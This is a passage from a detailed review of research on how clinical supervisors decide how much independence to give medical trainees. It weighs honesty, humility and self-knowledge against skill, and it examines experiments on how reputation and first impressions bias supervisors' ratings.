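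One trainee reported being allowed to do much more after starting to describe every step. The surgeon may have been responding to useful information, since a surgeon can stop a wrong cut if the trainee announces it first. But trainees can learn to narrate without getting better at judging where to cut, and a surgeon who rewards the narration itself will overrate them.

Following instructions is a similarly ambiguous sign that a trainee is ready to operate alone. Surgeons have good reason to let a trainee continue if she follows instructions, because they can correct her more safely. But one trainee described surgeons taking over when a movement merely differed from what they had in mind, and a trainee who always does what the surgeon wants gives little evidence of how she would operate alone.

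The synthesis covers many hospitals and surgical specialties, but the studies varied in quality. Ealing and colleagues judged that the interpretation of results fitted the stated method in 38 of the 60 studies. In only four did the researchers discuss their own influence on the research, which matters when the data are conversations they have to interpret.

### Confidence, questions and red flags

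Attendings in the study by Choo and colleagues took a resident's confidence as a sign of ability, but some saw overconfidence as a reason to supervise more closely. Surgeons described the same pattern, and one let residents who seemed confident do more of the operation, but stayed closer to the "cowboy or cowgirl" who might overstep.

Confidence and overconfidence can look alike, so a supervisor who hopes to judge a trainee's ability by her confidence may not be able to tell whether the trainee is as capable as she believes. Attendings dealt with this partly by listening for doubt. They generally welcomed some uncertainty because it suggested that the resident understood her limits, and they trusted residents who admitted those limits while still managing the patient well.

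Asking for help can likewise count for a trainee or, because supervisors do not welcome every question, against one. One Chicago attending did not trust the judgment of residents who failed to call and check in. Another thought that residents who knew their limits and asked for help would be less likely, when left alone, to attempt things they did not understand.

Al-Sulaiman, Heeneman and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing novice supervisors’ trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, interviewed 20 physicians in Saudi Arabia who had supervised for less than five years. These supervisors said they hesitated or lost trust when trainees reasoned poorly about clinical problems, were overconfident, failed to recognize how serious a case was, or asked questions below the expected level. One had expected a fourth-year resident to perform well but began to doubt him after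 he asked a treatment question that seemed fit for a second-year.

The supervisor had a point, since the question did reveal a gap in the resident's knowledge. But residents who are unsure of something basic most need to ask, and they also risk the most by asking. If they learn that simple questions lead to less independence, they may ask only about hard cases, where not knowing is more acceptable. The supervisor would then hear fewer worrying questions, even though the residents knew no more than before. A supervisor could avoid some of this by treating the question as a sign of weak knowledge but good discernment, and adjusting supervision only for that kind of case.

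Many of these new supervisors were cautious before they saw any warning signs. They were legally responsible for trainees' actions, and each trainee left after a three-month rotation. One closely supervised all new trainees, even senior ones, until they showed a certain level of progress. Above all, the supervisors wanted a "safe" doctor, someone who would rule out emergencies and recognize a serious condition. This resembles the Chicago attending's test of whether a resident could tell who was sick.

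### From 13 publications to the A RICH list

In *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, ten Cate and Chen (2020) analyzed 13 publications on the qualities supervisors consider important when deciding whether to entrust a trainee with work. They grouped the qualities into five themes, whose initials spell A RICH. The right-hand column gives the closest of Kennedy's dimensions.

| Quality | What it includes | Closest dimension in Kennedy |
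|---|---|---|
| Agency | Being proactive about work, the team, safety and one's own development | None |
| Reliability | Being conscientious, predictable, accountable and responsible | Conscientiousness |
| Integrity | Being truthful, benevolent and centered on the patient | Truthfulness |
| Capability | Specific knowledge and skills, experience, awareness of the situation | Knowledge and skill |
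| Humility | Recognizing limits, asking for help, being receptive to feedback | Discernment of limitations |

The main addition is agency, which fits reports from operating rooms that surgeons gave more independence to trainees who showed initiative and came prepared. Humility is also broader than discernment, because a trainee may know her limits and still resent correction.

The qualities can conflict. Chad was proactive when he performed the spinal tap that Dr. Gardner had advised against, but he was not receptive to her guidance. Conflicts can also occur within a single theme. Integrity covers both truthfulness and concern for patients, and a resident who exaggerates a patient's pain to get an earlier scan shows concern but is not truthful. Supervisors can use the list to identify which qualities to consider, but not to decide what to do when those qualities conflict.

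The 13 publications also aren't 13 independent confirmations, because researchers in this field often start with categories from earlier work. Choo and colleagues sorted their interviews into an existing framework and looked for new themes within it. Al-Sulaiman and colleagues coded theirs under the five groups of factors from Hauer's review. Ten Cate and colleagues took the wording of the first four trainee factors in their 2016 framework from Kennedy. Some agreement between these studies therefore comes from the categories they borrowed. Kennedy's dimensions are stronger evidence in this respect, since the researchers developed them from observation and interviews.

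### Reasons that supervisors can state

In interviews, supervisors also gave less than ideal reasons for their decisions. Attendings in Chicago admitted that they were less willing to trust a resident who had been absent, even when limits on working hours required the resident to go home, because they felt that someone who was not there could not know the patients well enough to make decisions. A resident's planned specialty also mattered. One senior resident checked small details more closely for an intern who was not going into internal medicine, "whether it's right or wrong". Neither reason is on the A RICH list, although absence does affect what a resident knows about the patients that day.

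However, supervisors can report only the reasons they are aware of. An attending who warms to a resident because they speak alike may sincerely say that the resident seemed confident. Hindsight may also have shaped the answers in the Chicago interviews, which took place within a week of the last night on call, when the attendings already knew how each resident had turned out. An attending who remembers learning all he needed to know about a resident on the first night may have forgotten the first nights when he got the wrong impression. In the Saudi study, the interviewer worked at the same institution as the supervisors, who may have wanted to appear careful. Nobody observed whether they acted as they described.

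Supervisors may also mean different things by trust. Hauer, Oza and colleagues (2015), in *How clinical supervisors develop trust in their trainees*, interviewed 43 internal medicine supervisors at two institutions about second- and third-year residents. The supervisors described trust in terms of either the resident's competence and leadership or how much supervision they needed to provide. The amount of supervision needed depends on the patients and how busy the ward is, as well as on the resident.

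Some of the new supervisors in Saudi Arabia spoke of "fake trust". There were too many patients to see, so they let trainees work alone despite doubts about their readiness. One was uncomfortable with this but saw no alternative.

Interviews also reveal little about how much each quality matters. Choo and colleagues identified 535 mentions of factors affecting trust, but how often people mention a factor is a poor measure of its influence. Supervisors might rarely bring up honesty because they assume nearly every resident is honest, yet refuse to rely on a resident they had caught lying. They might talk at length about medical knowledge because they see residents differ in it every day. Researchers have to make supervisors choose between qualities to find out how they weigh one against another.

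### A task where most of the list went unmentioned

Interviews about letting trainees supervise medical students produced a different set of qualities. For *Entrustment of student supervision to GP trainees*, Gehrke-Beck and Holzhausen (2025) interviewed nine general practitioners (GPs) in Germany and nine of the doctors training in their practices. They based their interview guide and first codes on existing models of entrustment, so they were alert to the familiar factors.

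The GPs wanted trainees who enjoyed teaching, taught well, had enough medical knowledge and knew how the practice worked. One expected a new trainee to need about six months to settle in. These answers fit capability, and enjoyment of teaching perhaps fits agency. None of the GPs explicitly mentioned reliability, integrity or humility.

GPs often mentioned circumstances that affected whether they let trainees teach students. They wanted relief from having students beside them all day, and they gave trainees time-consuming teaching tasks such as dementia tests. They kept students away from trainees who were visibly stressed by the Monday rush. No one described watching a trainee teach before handing over a student. Some also thought trainees needed no training to teach, including a GP who considered teaching to be "in our genes", while another wanted trainees to take a course on giving feedback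 and then practice with real students.

One explanation is that less seemed to be at stake. The GPs saw little direct risk to patients, and they worried more often about exhausting the trainees than about students learning something false. Another is that the trainees were already treating patients under indirect supervision, which was a harder test, so a GP who doubted their honesty would have had reason to act long before the students arrived. Gehrke-Beck and Holzhausen caution that reliability and humility may have influenced the decisions without coming up in the interviews.

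The GPs' reasoning suggests that humility, at least, played a part. They did not see gaps in a trainee's knowledge as an obstacle to teaching, because the trainee could always come and ask. But this works only if the trainee notices the gap and is willing to admit it, possibly in front of a student.

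## How much honesty, diligence and self-knowledge count against skill

Researchers have studied how much qualities such as honesty matter relative to skill by asking supervisors when they would entrust particular tasks to trainees, having supervisors rank or rate lists of qualities, and comparing trainees' qualities with how much independence they received.

### What anesthetists expected of each year

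Sterkenburg, Barach and colleagues (2010) surveyed 32 attending anesthetists and 31 residents at University Medical Center Utrecht, in the Netherlands, for *When Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?* They asked when attendings should entrust residents with each of six critical tasks. The attendings disagreed about how much independence to give, particularly to residents in their second, third and fourth years, so a third-year resident could meet one attending's expectations and fall short of another's. Seniority seems to be the weakest guide in these middle years, when other qualities can therefore influence the decision most.

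Sterkenburg and colleagues also interviewed ten attendings and ten residents, using short case descriptions as prompts. They sorted the factors behind entrustment into four groups: the resident, the attending, the clinical context and the task. Ten Cate and colleagues later used the same four and added the relationship between supervisor and trainee. These groups do not show how much a resident's honesty or diligence matters compared with skill.

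### Making supervisors choose

In *Essential facets of competence that enable trust in medical graduates*, Wijnen-Meijer, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2013) gave experienced Dutch and German physician educators a list of 25 qualities that an earlier Dutch study had found relevant to entrustment. Each educator had to give five qualities a score of 5, five a score of 4, and so on down to 1, which forced them to put some qualities below others. Only 16 of the 60 people approached took part, eight from each country.

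Knowing one's limits, which all eight Dutch educators rated 4 or 5, ranked second, behind a scientifically grounded way of working. Coping with uncertainty, which might seem closely related, ranked 24th.

Responsibility came eighth on average, but raters disagreed sharply about it. The eight Germans gave it a mean of exactly 3, and the published spread fits only one set of scores: three 5s, a 4, a 2 and three 1s. Three of the eight therefore thought it among the most important qualities on the list, while three others thought it among the least important.

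The list included neither truthfulness nor conscientiousness. Wijnen-Meijer and colleagues assume that the educators would have scored both highly. That is plausible, but only five qualities could receive a 5, so a high score for truthfulness would have lowered another quality's score, and nobody knows which one.

In *When to trust our learners?*, Duijn, Welink and colleagues (2018) asked clinical teachers in Utrecht what information they would want before letting a learner work without direct supervision. Eight medical teachers started from the example of a lumbar puncture, and nine veterinary teachers from a caesarean section in a cow. The teachers took turns naming items, then each ranked a top five, with five points for the first choice and one for the last.

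The medical teachers gave the most points, 31, to whether the learner knows when the procedure is needed. Consistent and predictable behavior came second with 22, and observing the learner personally came third with 19. Learners' own judgment of whether they could do the task received one point. The medical teachers also mentioned asking for supervision in time, but none put it in their top five. The veterinary teachers valued self-judgment more, giving it nine points, and they gave four to asking for supervision in time. Neither group's list had an item for honesty as such. The items Duijn and colleagues classed as integrity were talking through each step with the supervisor and considering the patient's welfare.

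Self-knowledge ranked near the top of one list and near the bottom of another, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. Wijnen-Meijer's educators were considering trainees in general, while Duijn's medical teachers were considering a single procedure in which a learner can do harm before anyone can answer a call. The top item also overlaps slightly with self-knowledge. One veterinary teacher described it as knowing when to carry out a task and when not to. In the case of Chad's tap, the technique was fine, and the doubt was about whether to do the tap at all.

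Results differ again when respondents rate each factor separately instead of choosing between them. *Factors Influencing the Entrustment of Resident Operative Autonomy*, by Senders, Brady and colleagues, asked 60 surgeons and 38 residents in one US program how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements about what earns independence. The surgeons rated clinical skill at 6.28, time spent working together at 5.90, taking ownership of patients at 5.32 and reputation at 5.12. When asked to choose up to three barriers to independence, 72% of the surgeons chose low skill, but fewer than 10% of respondents chose poor reputation. Respondents can agree that a factor matters and still leave it out when limited to three choices.

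One of the few lists that did include honesty comes from Taiwan. In *Bridging the Gap*, Chang, Chuang and colleagues (2022) collected statements about supervision decisions from published research and interviews with emergency physicians, then asked a panel of 11 clinical educators to rate 130 of them. The panel agreed on 54, which covered honesty and humility, awareness of personal limits, willingness to seek help, and dependability in finishing tasks. The researchers kept only statements with a median score of 5, the maximum, and little variation between panelists, so all 54 are effectively tied. Honesty and humility also shared one statement, so it is unclear which of them the panel was endorsing. The list was built for a later study in which participants would sort the statements by importance.

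| Study | Skill or knowledge | Diligence or reliability | Self-knowledge | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijnen-Meijer and colleagues, 16 educators | Scientifically grounded work: 1st of 25 | Responsibility: 8th | 2nd | Not on the list |
| Duijn and colleagues, 8 medical teachers | Knowing when to do the task: 1st | Consistency: 2nd | Own judgment of competence: 9th | No item |
| Duijn and colleagues, 9 veterinary teachers | Knowledge for the task: 1st | Consistency: joint 4th | Own judgment of competence: joint 4th | No item |
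| Senders and colleagues, 60 surgeons | 6.28 out of 7 | Patient ownership: 5.32 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Chang and colleagues, 11 educators | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, together with humility |

Some form of skill or knowledge ranks first in every row that gives a ranking. The honesty column is mostly empty because researchers seldom asked about honesty, so the gaps are a poor reason to think it matters less.

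### Personality and written feedback

Another approach is to measure trainees' qualities and see whether they are associated with greater independence. Peters, Garbe and colleagues (2024), in *Big five personality traits of medical students and workplace performance*, surveyed 880 final-year German medical students. They completed a short personality questionnaire and reported how closely supervisors had watched them on 12 kinds of work, such as taking a history or drawing up a treatment plan.

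Students who described themselves as more conscientious reported slightly more independence. The correlation reached 0.17 for working up a case from research evidence, but was about zero for obtaining consent and for advising patients. The personality model has no separate scale for honesty. Peters and colleagues suggest that integrity and humility correspond to agreeableness, whose correlation with independence was at most 0.12. Neuroticism, roughly a tendency to worry, had the strongest correlation, at up to −0.23. For the 11 kinds of work where personality predicted independence, the five traits together explained 0.8% to 7.5% of the differences in independence.

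These effects are small, though the questionnaire probably understates them. It measured conscientiousness with only three questions, and the answers to them were not very consistent. Correcting for this inconsistency alone would raise the highest correlation from 0.17 to about 0.23. The link with neuroticism is also hard to interpret. Supervisors may trust anxious students less, or anxious students may ask for more supervision, which could be good judgment. The study did not measure skill separately, so its results can't show how the influence of personality compares with that of skill.

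*Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses* (Gin, ten Cate and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 24,187 feedback records from one US medical school, covering 552 students and 4,926 supervisors. Each record had a rating from 1 to 4 of how independently the student had worked and a short comment explaining it. The researchers used a language model to convert the comments into numbers and a statistical procedure to extract the main themes, then read sample comments to work out what each theme was about.

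In supervisors' comments, the theme most closely tied to trust was a concise, thorough or organized oral presentation. Each standard deviation increase in this theme was associated with 37% higher odds of a higher trust rating. Effective communication with patients came next, at 29%. Oral presentation was also the top theme in comments by students, who wrote 85% of the records and gave slightly higher trust ratings than supervisors, by 0.08 points. Neither honesty nor knowledge of one's limits was among the themes most closely tied to the ratings.

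However, the method would probably have missed serious concerns about honesty, which might come up in a few dozen of the 24,000 records. It picked out the themes that varied most across all comments, and the 17 it kept covered a third of the total variation. Supervisors also have good reason to leave such concerns out of the comments, which averaged 37 words and were feedback for the student. A supervisor who suspects a student of inventing a result would more likely call the course director.

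Humility does appear in letters of evaluation, which are written for someone else to read. *Unveiling Humility in Emergency Medicine Chief Residents* compared letters about medical students who later became chief residents, a leadership role, with letters about students who did not. Signs of humility, most often openness to feedback, appeared in 31 of 52 letters for the future chiefs and 13 of 52 for the others. The comparison did not control for skill, so the future chiefs may also have been better clinicians.

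### Can a supervisor check self-knowledge?

Supervisors who value self-knowledge need a way to tell which trainees have it. The obvious check, comparing trainees' ratings of themselves with their supervisors' ratings, has produced conflicting results.

In Utrecht, first-year residents reported working above the level expected for their year and considered themselves able to do so, while fifth-year residents reported working below the expected level. The first-years may have been overconfident, but Sterkenburg and colleagues compared the residents' views with attendings' expectations for a whole year group, so some of these residents may have been better than average and known it.

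In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment* (Castanelli, Woods and colleagues, 2024), 113 pairs of trainees and supervisors at three hospitals in Australia and New Zealand separately rated how much supervision the trainee needed for a case they had just done together. The scale ran from 1 (the supervisor would not leave the trainee alone in the operating room for any period) to 9 (the trainee could manage the case like a supervisor).

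Here the trainees were more cautious than their supervisors, rating themselves 6.1 on average against the supervisors' 6.8. The two ratings correlated at 0.71, matched exactly in 32% of cases and fell within one point of each other in 66%. Most of these trainees were far along in their training, all had volunteered, and they were judging one finished case, which is easier than judging one's ability in general.

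Trainees with low ratings from supervisors overrated themselves more often. Of those whom supervisors rated 6 or below, 26% gave themselves a higher rating, compared with 8% of those rated 7 or above. Much of this difference could be an artifact rather than evidence that weaker trainees know themselves less well. Trainees whom supervisors rate 9, the top of the scale, cannot rate themselves higher. A low rating may also partly reflect a strict supervisor, which makes the trainee's own rating look inflated. Castanelli and colleagues found a correlation of −0.35 between the supervisor's rating and how far the trainee's exceeded it. If two sets of ratings are equally spread out and correlate at 0.71, arithmetic alone makes that figure about −0.38, or −√((1 − 0.71)/2).

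The written comments are better evidence because they show what each person noticed. One trainee reported managing a case independently and chose a 7. The supervisor chose a 3 and described having to step in, for instance when the monitoring was not working. The trainee had recognized that the patient's high body weight might make the airway difficult, but not that it could also make it hard to get a needle into a vein, which the planned intravenous anesthetic required. If the supervisor had been at home, this trainee might not have known to call for help.

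Sometimes the trainee's rating is more accurate than the supervisor's. In another case, a trainee's first attempts at a spinal anesthetic failed, and the supervisor talked the trainee through a different approach. The supervisor considered this minimal help and chose a 7, while the trainee considered it crucial and chose a 2. A supervisor who assumed his own rating was correct would have marked this trainee down for poor self-knowledge, even though the trainee had correctly identified the step that could not have been done without help.

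Agreement on ratings is therefore only a rough test. A supervisor learns more by asking the trainee, before the case, where it could go wrong and when they would call for help, then comparing the answers with what happens.

### Weighted sum or veto

These studies all tend to treat trust as a sum of a trainee's qualities. Supervisors may instead require some qualities and refuse independence to any trainee who lacks one, even if the trainee's other strengths would make the total high enough.

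Suppose a supervisor scores trainees out of 10 on skill and honesty, weights skill at 0.7 and honesty at 0.3, and lets anyone with a weighted total of at least 6 work alone. A second supervisor uses the same formula but refuses anyone whose honesty score is below 5.

| Trainee | Skill | Honesty | Total | Weighted sum only | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | Works alone | Supervised |
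| D | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | Works alone | Works alone |
| E | 5 | 7 | 5.6 | Supervised | Supervised |

The first supervisor considers C and D equally trustworthy, and would pass C even with an honesty score of zero, because C's skill alone contributes 6.3 points. C's skill makes no difference to the second supervisor's decision.

Researchers could easily miss a veto in the kind of data they have collected. In a hypothetical group of 100 trainees, supervisors know that two have lied. They refuse both and let half of the other 98 work alone on the basis of skill. Across the whole group, honesty then correlates with independence at only 0.14 and explains about 2% of the differences, because so few trainees are known to have lied, even though a known lie always ruled out independence. The low correlations in the German personality study could mean that supervisors give character little weight, but they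 don't rule out a veto.

Supervisors have good reason to treat honesty as a requirement rather than one score to add to the others. Much of what they know about a trainee's skill comes from the trainee's own reports. If those reports are unreliable, so is a high skill score, and adding it to a low honesty score makes little sense. The argument is weaker when the supervisor can watch the work herself. Supervisors might therefore sensibly bar a dishonest resident from working alone at night but still let him operate under direct supervision. Some skills are requirements too. For example, an honest resident still isn't qualified to do a spinal tap if he has never learned how.

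A few supervisors describe something like a veto. The new supervisor in the study by Al-Sulaiman and colleagues watched even senior trainees closely until they showed progress, a condition that concerned performance and didn't mention honesty. In *Exploring the Failed Implementation of an Entrustable Professional Activities-Based Curriculum*, a study of a pediatric residency, a supervisor described believing anything some residents reported when they called, but carefully rechecking every assessment from others. This trust is close to all or nothing and covers every topic. But the study links such trust to personal sympathy as well as experience, so the supervisor may have been distrusting residents he or she disliked as much as those who had proved unreliable.

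### An experiment that would separate them

The two rules disagree most about highly skilled trainees with a known record of lying, but such trainees are rare on the wards, so researchers would have to invent them. One way to do this is policy capturing, in which participants judge a series of short scenarios, or vignettes. The researcher varies several features of the scenarios independently and infers from the judgments how much each feature counted. In *Age-Differential Effects of Job Characteristics on Job Attraction*, for example, participants read descriptions of jobs that differed in autonomy, variety, significance and feedback, and rated how attractive each job was.

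Scenarios about entrustment could each describe a resident who wants to do a lumbar puncture at night while the supervisor is at home. The resident's skill is low, moderate or high. In every scenario, the resident forgot to check a blood result earlier that day. When the supervisor asks about it, the resident admits the lapse in half the scenarios and invents a normal value in the other half. Because the lapse is always the same, the two halves differ in honesty but not in diligence. The scenarios could also vary the resident's self-knowledge, shown by whether the resident has a record of calling for help in time. Three levels of skill, two of honesty and two of self-knowledge make 12 scenarios.

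Supervisors would rate how much independence they would allow, perhaps on the nine-point scale from the anesthesia study. The invented figures below show what each rule predicts.

| Resident's skill | Honest | Dishonest, if supervisors use a weighted sum | Dishonest, if supervisors use a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Moderate | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| High | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Supervisors might add up weighted scores for honesty and skill, so that dishonesty lowers the total by the same two points at every level of skill, or they might refuse to trust any resident who has lied, however skilled. They would make the same decision about an unskilled resident under either rule, so an experiment without highly skilled residents who lie could not show which rule they use.

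Each supervisor would need to judge all 12 scenarios, because averages across supervisors can hide the rules individuals use. If half the supervisors used a veto and the other half ignored honesty, the average ratings for dishonest residents would be 3, 4 and 5. That looks like a moderate penalty that grows with skill, though no supervisor applied one. However, supervisors who see many versions may guess the purpose and give the answer that sounds principled. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, an experiment on moral judgments about drug misuse in a work team, gave each person only one of eight vignettes. This prevented comparisons between versions, but the design cannot reveal an individual's rule.

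Some supervisors are stricter with everyone, so the analysis must also separate the effects of the scenario from differences between the people judging it. *African American women perceptions of physician trustworthiness* did this by applying a two-level statistical model to women's judgments of vignettes about physicians who differed in race, gender and age.

The results might fit neither rule. *The relationship between trust and humility*, a systematic review of research mostly outside medicine, includes a study in which asking questions affected trust differently depending on whether people already doubted the asker's competence or humility. Similarly, a supervisor might see a call for help as good judgment in a skilled resident but as confirmation of weakness in an unskilled one. The 12 scenarios could reveal this pattern because they combine every level of skill with both records of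 calling for help.

No one appears to have published an experiment that has supervisors weigh a trainee's honesty against skill in this way. Sterkenburg's case descriptions were prompts for discussion and did not vary the resident's qualities systematically. Green, Farber and colleagues (2000) did a somewhat similar survey of trainees. To see which circumstances made deception more likely, they gave internal medicine residents at four teaching hospitals one of two versions of a set of vignettes and asked how likely the residents would be to deceive another physician. The answers could help researchers write believable lapses in honesty for supervisors to judge.

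## Experiments on first impressions and reputation

Researchers have tested a related question: whether a trainee's reputation changes how supervisors judge the trainee's work. Every rater watches the same filmed performance, and the researchers vary only what raters hear about the trainee beforehand. Any difference in the ratings beyond chance must then come from what the raters heard.

### Halo, assimilation and contrast

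*The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* notes that a halo effect, in which one impression influences the judgment of other qualities, can begin with performance in a single area as well as with a first impression. For example, an examiner who likes how warmly a student speaks to a frightened patient may also give her a high mark for a poorly performed abdominal examination.

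Supervisors' scores show a pattern that looks like a halo effect. Many hospitals use the mini-Clinical Evaluation Exercise (mini-CEX), a short form on which a supervisor scores several aspects of an observed patient encounter. *Variability and dimensionality of students’ and supervisors’ mini-CEX scores* found that all six scores rose and fell together, even those for counselling and organization, which seem to have little in common. However, students who counsel well may also be better organized, which could produce the same pattern without a halo effect.

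In assimilation, a supervisor's judgment shifts toward what the supervisor already believes. If a resident pauses before prescribing an antibiotic, an attending who has heard he is careless may assume he has forgotten the dose, while one who has heard he is careful may assume he is checking for allergies.

Contrast shifts a supervisor's judgment of a trainee away from the standard set by the previous one. After a month with an outstanding resident, an attending may find an average one slow. Conversely, *The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills* warns that a learner with marginal skills may look better to a supervisor who has just watched a poor one.

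Humphrey-Murto, D'Aoust and colleagues (2025), in *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters*, report that assimilation (a rating shifting toward earlier information) often follows secondhand information, while contrast (a rating shifting away from it) often follows performances the rater has watched. A bad report could therefore lower a resident's next rating, while a bad first day that the rater watched could raise it.

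### Strong and weak reports about the same performance

When one supervisor passes information about a trainee to the next, educators call it "learner handover". According to Snell in *Of course I am not biased!*, many institutions forbid it, at least formally, partly for fear of biasing later assessments.

*How Biased Are You?* (Shaw, Wood and colleagues, 2021) tested whether earlier reports about learners influence the scores assessors give them. The participants were 42 faculty members and final-year residents at the University of Ottawa, and all watched six videos of average performances. One group first read favorable reports about the learners, another read unfavorable reports, and a third read nothing. On the nine-point mini-CEX scale, the favorable group gave a mean score of 5.97 and the unfavorable group 5.29, a difference of 0.81 standard deviations.

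Of the 28 raters who read reports, 22 guessed the purpose of the experiment, but knowing about the bias evidently did not remove it. Half believed that the reports had not influenced them, and Snell notes that 71% said they had tried to ignore the reports or had not used them.

Even without a full report, a one-word label may affect how people rate a learner. In *The Power of One Word to Paint a Halo or a Horn*, Seehusen, Kleinheksel and colleagues (2023) told people at a medical education conference that the learner they were about to watch was either "above-average" or "below-average". The mean score was 15.10 out of 30 from those told "above-average" and 12.49 from those told "below-average".

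*Benefits and Concerns with Educational Handovers* (Sykes, 2021) describes an experiment by Dory and colleagues that found no such bias. They had 72 supervisors watch two videos. Twenty-one supervisors read that the resident was weak in medical expertise, 30 read that the resident was weak in communication, and 21 read no report. The groups' mean scores were 5.0, 4.9 and 5.2, differences that chance could easily produce. The reports did change what supervisors wrote about. Communication took up 63% of the comments from those who had read that it was weak, compared with 50% in the group without a report.

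This result conflicts less with the other two than it appears to. Dory and colleagues compared bad reports with no report, and Shaw and colleagues found no significant difference in that comparison either. They did find one between good and bad reports, the comparison that Seehusen and colleagues also made. The weaknesses in Dory's reports were also minor, whereas Shaw's bad reports described a resident who was weak in every area.

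### Five videos of one average resident

Supervisors usually see a resident more than once, so a false reputation might wear off. In an older psychology experiment with written descriptions of employees, it wore off by about the fourth performance. Humphrey-Murto and colleagues therefore made five videos, 7 to 11 minutes long, in which a real family medicine resident, trained to give an average performance, treated a different patient in each.

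The 57 raters came from five Canadian universities, and 52 were faculty members. One group of 19 received a strong report, another group of 19 received a weak report, and the remaining 19 received no report. Those who received a report saw it once, before the first video. After each video, all raters scored the resident on an entrustment scale from 1 (the rater would have needed to do the task) to 5 (the rater would not have needed to be there).

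| Patient's problem | Strong report | No report | Weak report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heart failure | 3.84 | 3.89 | 4.00 |
| 2. Severe urinary infection | 2.89 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 3. Heart attack | 3.74 | 3.74 | 3.79 |
| 4. Infected knee joint | 3.21 | 2.79 | 3.47 |
| 5. Bleeding in the upper gut | 3.42 | 3.26 | 3.84 |
| Mean of all five | 3.42 | 3.26 | 3.62 |

The reports had no significant overall effect on entrustment (P = .12), mini-CEX scores or how favorable the written feedback was. The resident's performance in each video mattered much more. The mean rating fell from 3.91 for the first video to 2.84 for the second, a drop three times as large as the widest gap between the groups' overall means.

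Entrustment ratings differed significantly for only one of the five videos, the infected knee, where raters with the weak report unexpectedly trusted the resident more than raters with no report. With five videos to compare, one such result could easily be chance. In their comments on the first video, raters with the strong report were more positive than the others, as assimilation would predict, but their entrustment ratings were no higher.

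Humphrey-Murto and colleagues planned for 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Shaw's, 0.68 points on the mini-CEX. On the entrustment scale, 19 raters per group gave them that chance only for differences of about half a point or more. They estimate that detecting differences as small as the ones they found would have required close to 200 raters per group.

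Low power alone does not explain the result, however, because raters with the weak report gave the highest ratings, so a larger experiment with the same means would have found the opposite of assimilation. The published means and standard deviations give a rough 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. On the mini-CEX, the strong report could have lowered scores by about 0.96 points relative to the weak one or raised them by up to 0.40. Shaw's 0.68 lies outside that range, so an effect of that size probably did not occur with these videos.

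Humphrey-Murto and colleagues consider several explanations:

- The first performance turned out to be stronger than intended. Raters may have marked the later ones down by contrast, which could have hidden the effect of the report. But this can't explain why the groups already agreed on the first video.
- Only 23 of the 38 raters who received a report found it credible. Those who doubted it mainly said that it did not match what they saw.
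- Raters in an experiment may judge more analytically than supervisors who are busy and interrupted, and who may therefore lean more on what they have heard.
- The resident was a white man, chosen to keep other biases out. A bad report might do more damage to someone who also faces prejudice.

The researchers think it unlikely that raters noticed a bias and corrected for it. Only 29% guessed the study's purpose, compared with 78% in Shaw's experiment, where the reports did affect scores.

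### How fast raters settle, and whether they change their minds

Supervisors also form impressions without any report. Wood (2014), in *Exploring the role of first impressions in rater-based assessments*, proposed studying these quick judgments as one possible reason why raters' scores vary so much. Govaerts, Van de Wiel and colleagues (2012), in *Workplace-based assessment*, asked 34 supervisors in general practice to think aloud while watching students with patients, and to signal when they felt able to judge. Most began forming an impression of the student as a person as soon as they started watching. They guessed at the student's knowledge and personality, and made predictions, for example that the student would become an excellent doctor.

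*The Influence of First Impressions on Subsequent Ratings within an OSCE Station* (Wood, Chan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a physician's early judgment of a trainee predicts the final one. An OSCE is an exam in which trainees move between stations and perform a clinical task at each. Twenty-three physicians rated six filmed trainees after 60 seconds and again at the end. The two ratings were significantly correlated for only three of the six trainees. Raters who felt sure of their first impression were no less likely to change it.

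The early ratings correlated at 0.59 with experts' ratings, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.90. The experiment had too few trainees to establish whether the first minute was informative.

Later experiments used trainees whose performance changed partway through. In *Implicit versus explicit first impressions in performance-based assessment* (2023), raters' mean score dropped from 5.94 to 3.02 when trainees started well and then did poorly, and rose from 2.44 to 3.96 when they started poorly and then improved. Another group gave no early rating, and its final scores did not differ significantly from those of raters who had given one, so stating a first impression did not seem to commit raters to it.

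*Adjustment of Assessors' First Impressions Differs by Student Ethnicity* (Steinmann, Otto and colleagues, 2025) found similar revisions among 81 physicians in the Netherlands. On a ten-point scale, ratings of students who started well and then deteriorated fell from about 7.3 after one minute to 4.1 after five. Ratings of students who started badly and recovered rose from about 5.0 to 7.2. Revisions in both directions were larger for students from ethnic minorities, perhaps because raters scrutinized them more.

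Raters can therefore abandon a first impression when the evidence against it is plain and they have to keep watching. On a ward, mistakes may be less obvious, and an attending who is impressed on the first night may stop checking the resident's work.

### Error or useful information?

In these experiments, bias means that information from outside the video changed the score. But a first impression can also be accurate. Klusmann, Knorr and Hampe (2022), in *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, studied 196 applicants to a medical school in Hamburg, who took a series of five-minute interviews and role plays. Within 30 seconds of each applicant entering, before the task began, raters recorded whether the applicant seemed qualified to study medicine.

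These impressions correlated at 0.49 with ratings of the applicants' performance. Both weakly predicted scores on communication exams 18 months later, but combining them predicted the scores no better than using either alone. The five-minute task therefore added little to what raters had picked up in the first half minute.

Klusmann and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which strangers' judgments from brief observations correlated at 0.39 with outcomes such as teaching effectiveness and supervisors' evaluations, accounting for about 15% of the variation. *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, a later review, likewise concluded that short samples of behavior can predict outcomes adequately, but that much depends on what researchers measure and how long the samples are.

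First impressions still call for caution, because people agree about strangers more than they judge them accurately. In one study that Klusmann and colleagues describe, raters expected students with attractive faces to do better academically, but attractiveness was unrelated to the students' results. In another, narcissists made an especially good first impression. When two attendings both like a new resident, they may only be responding to the resident's charm.

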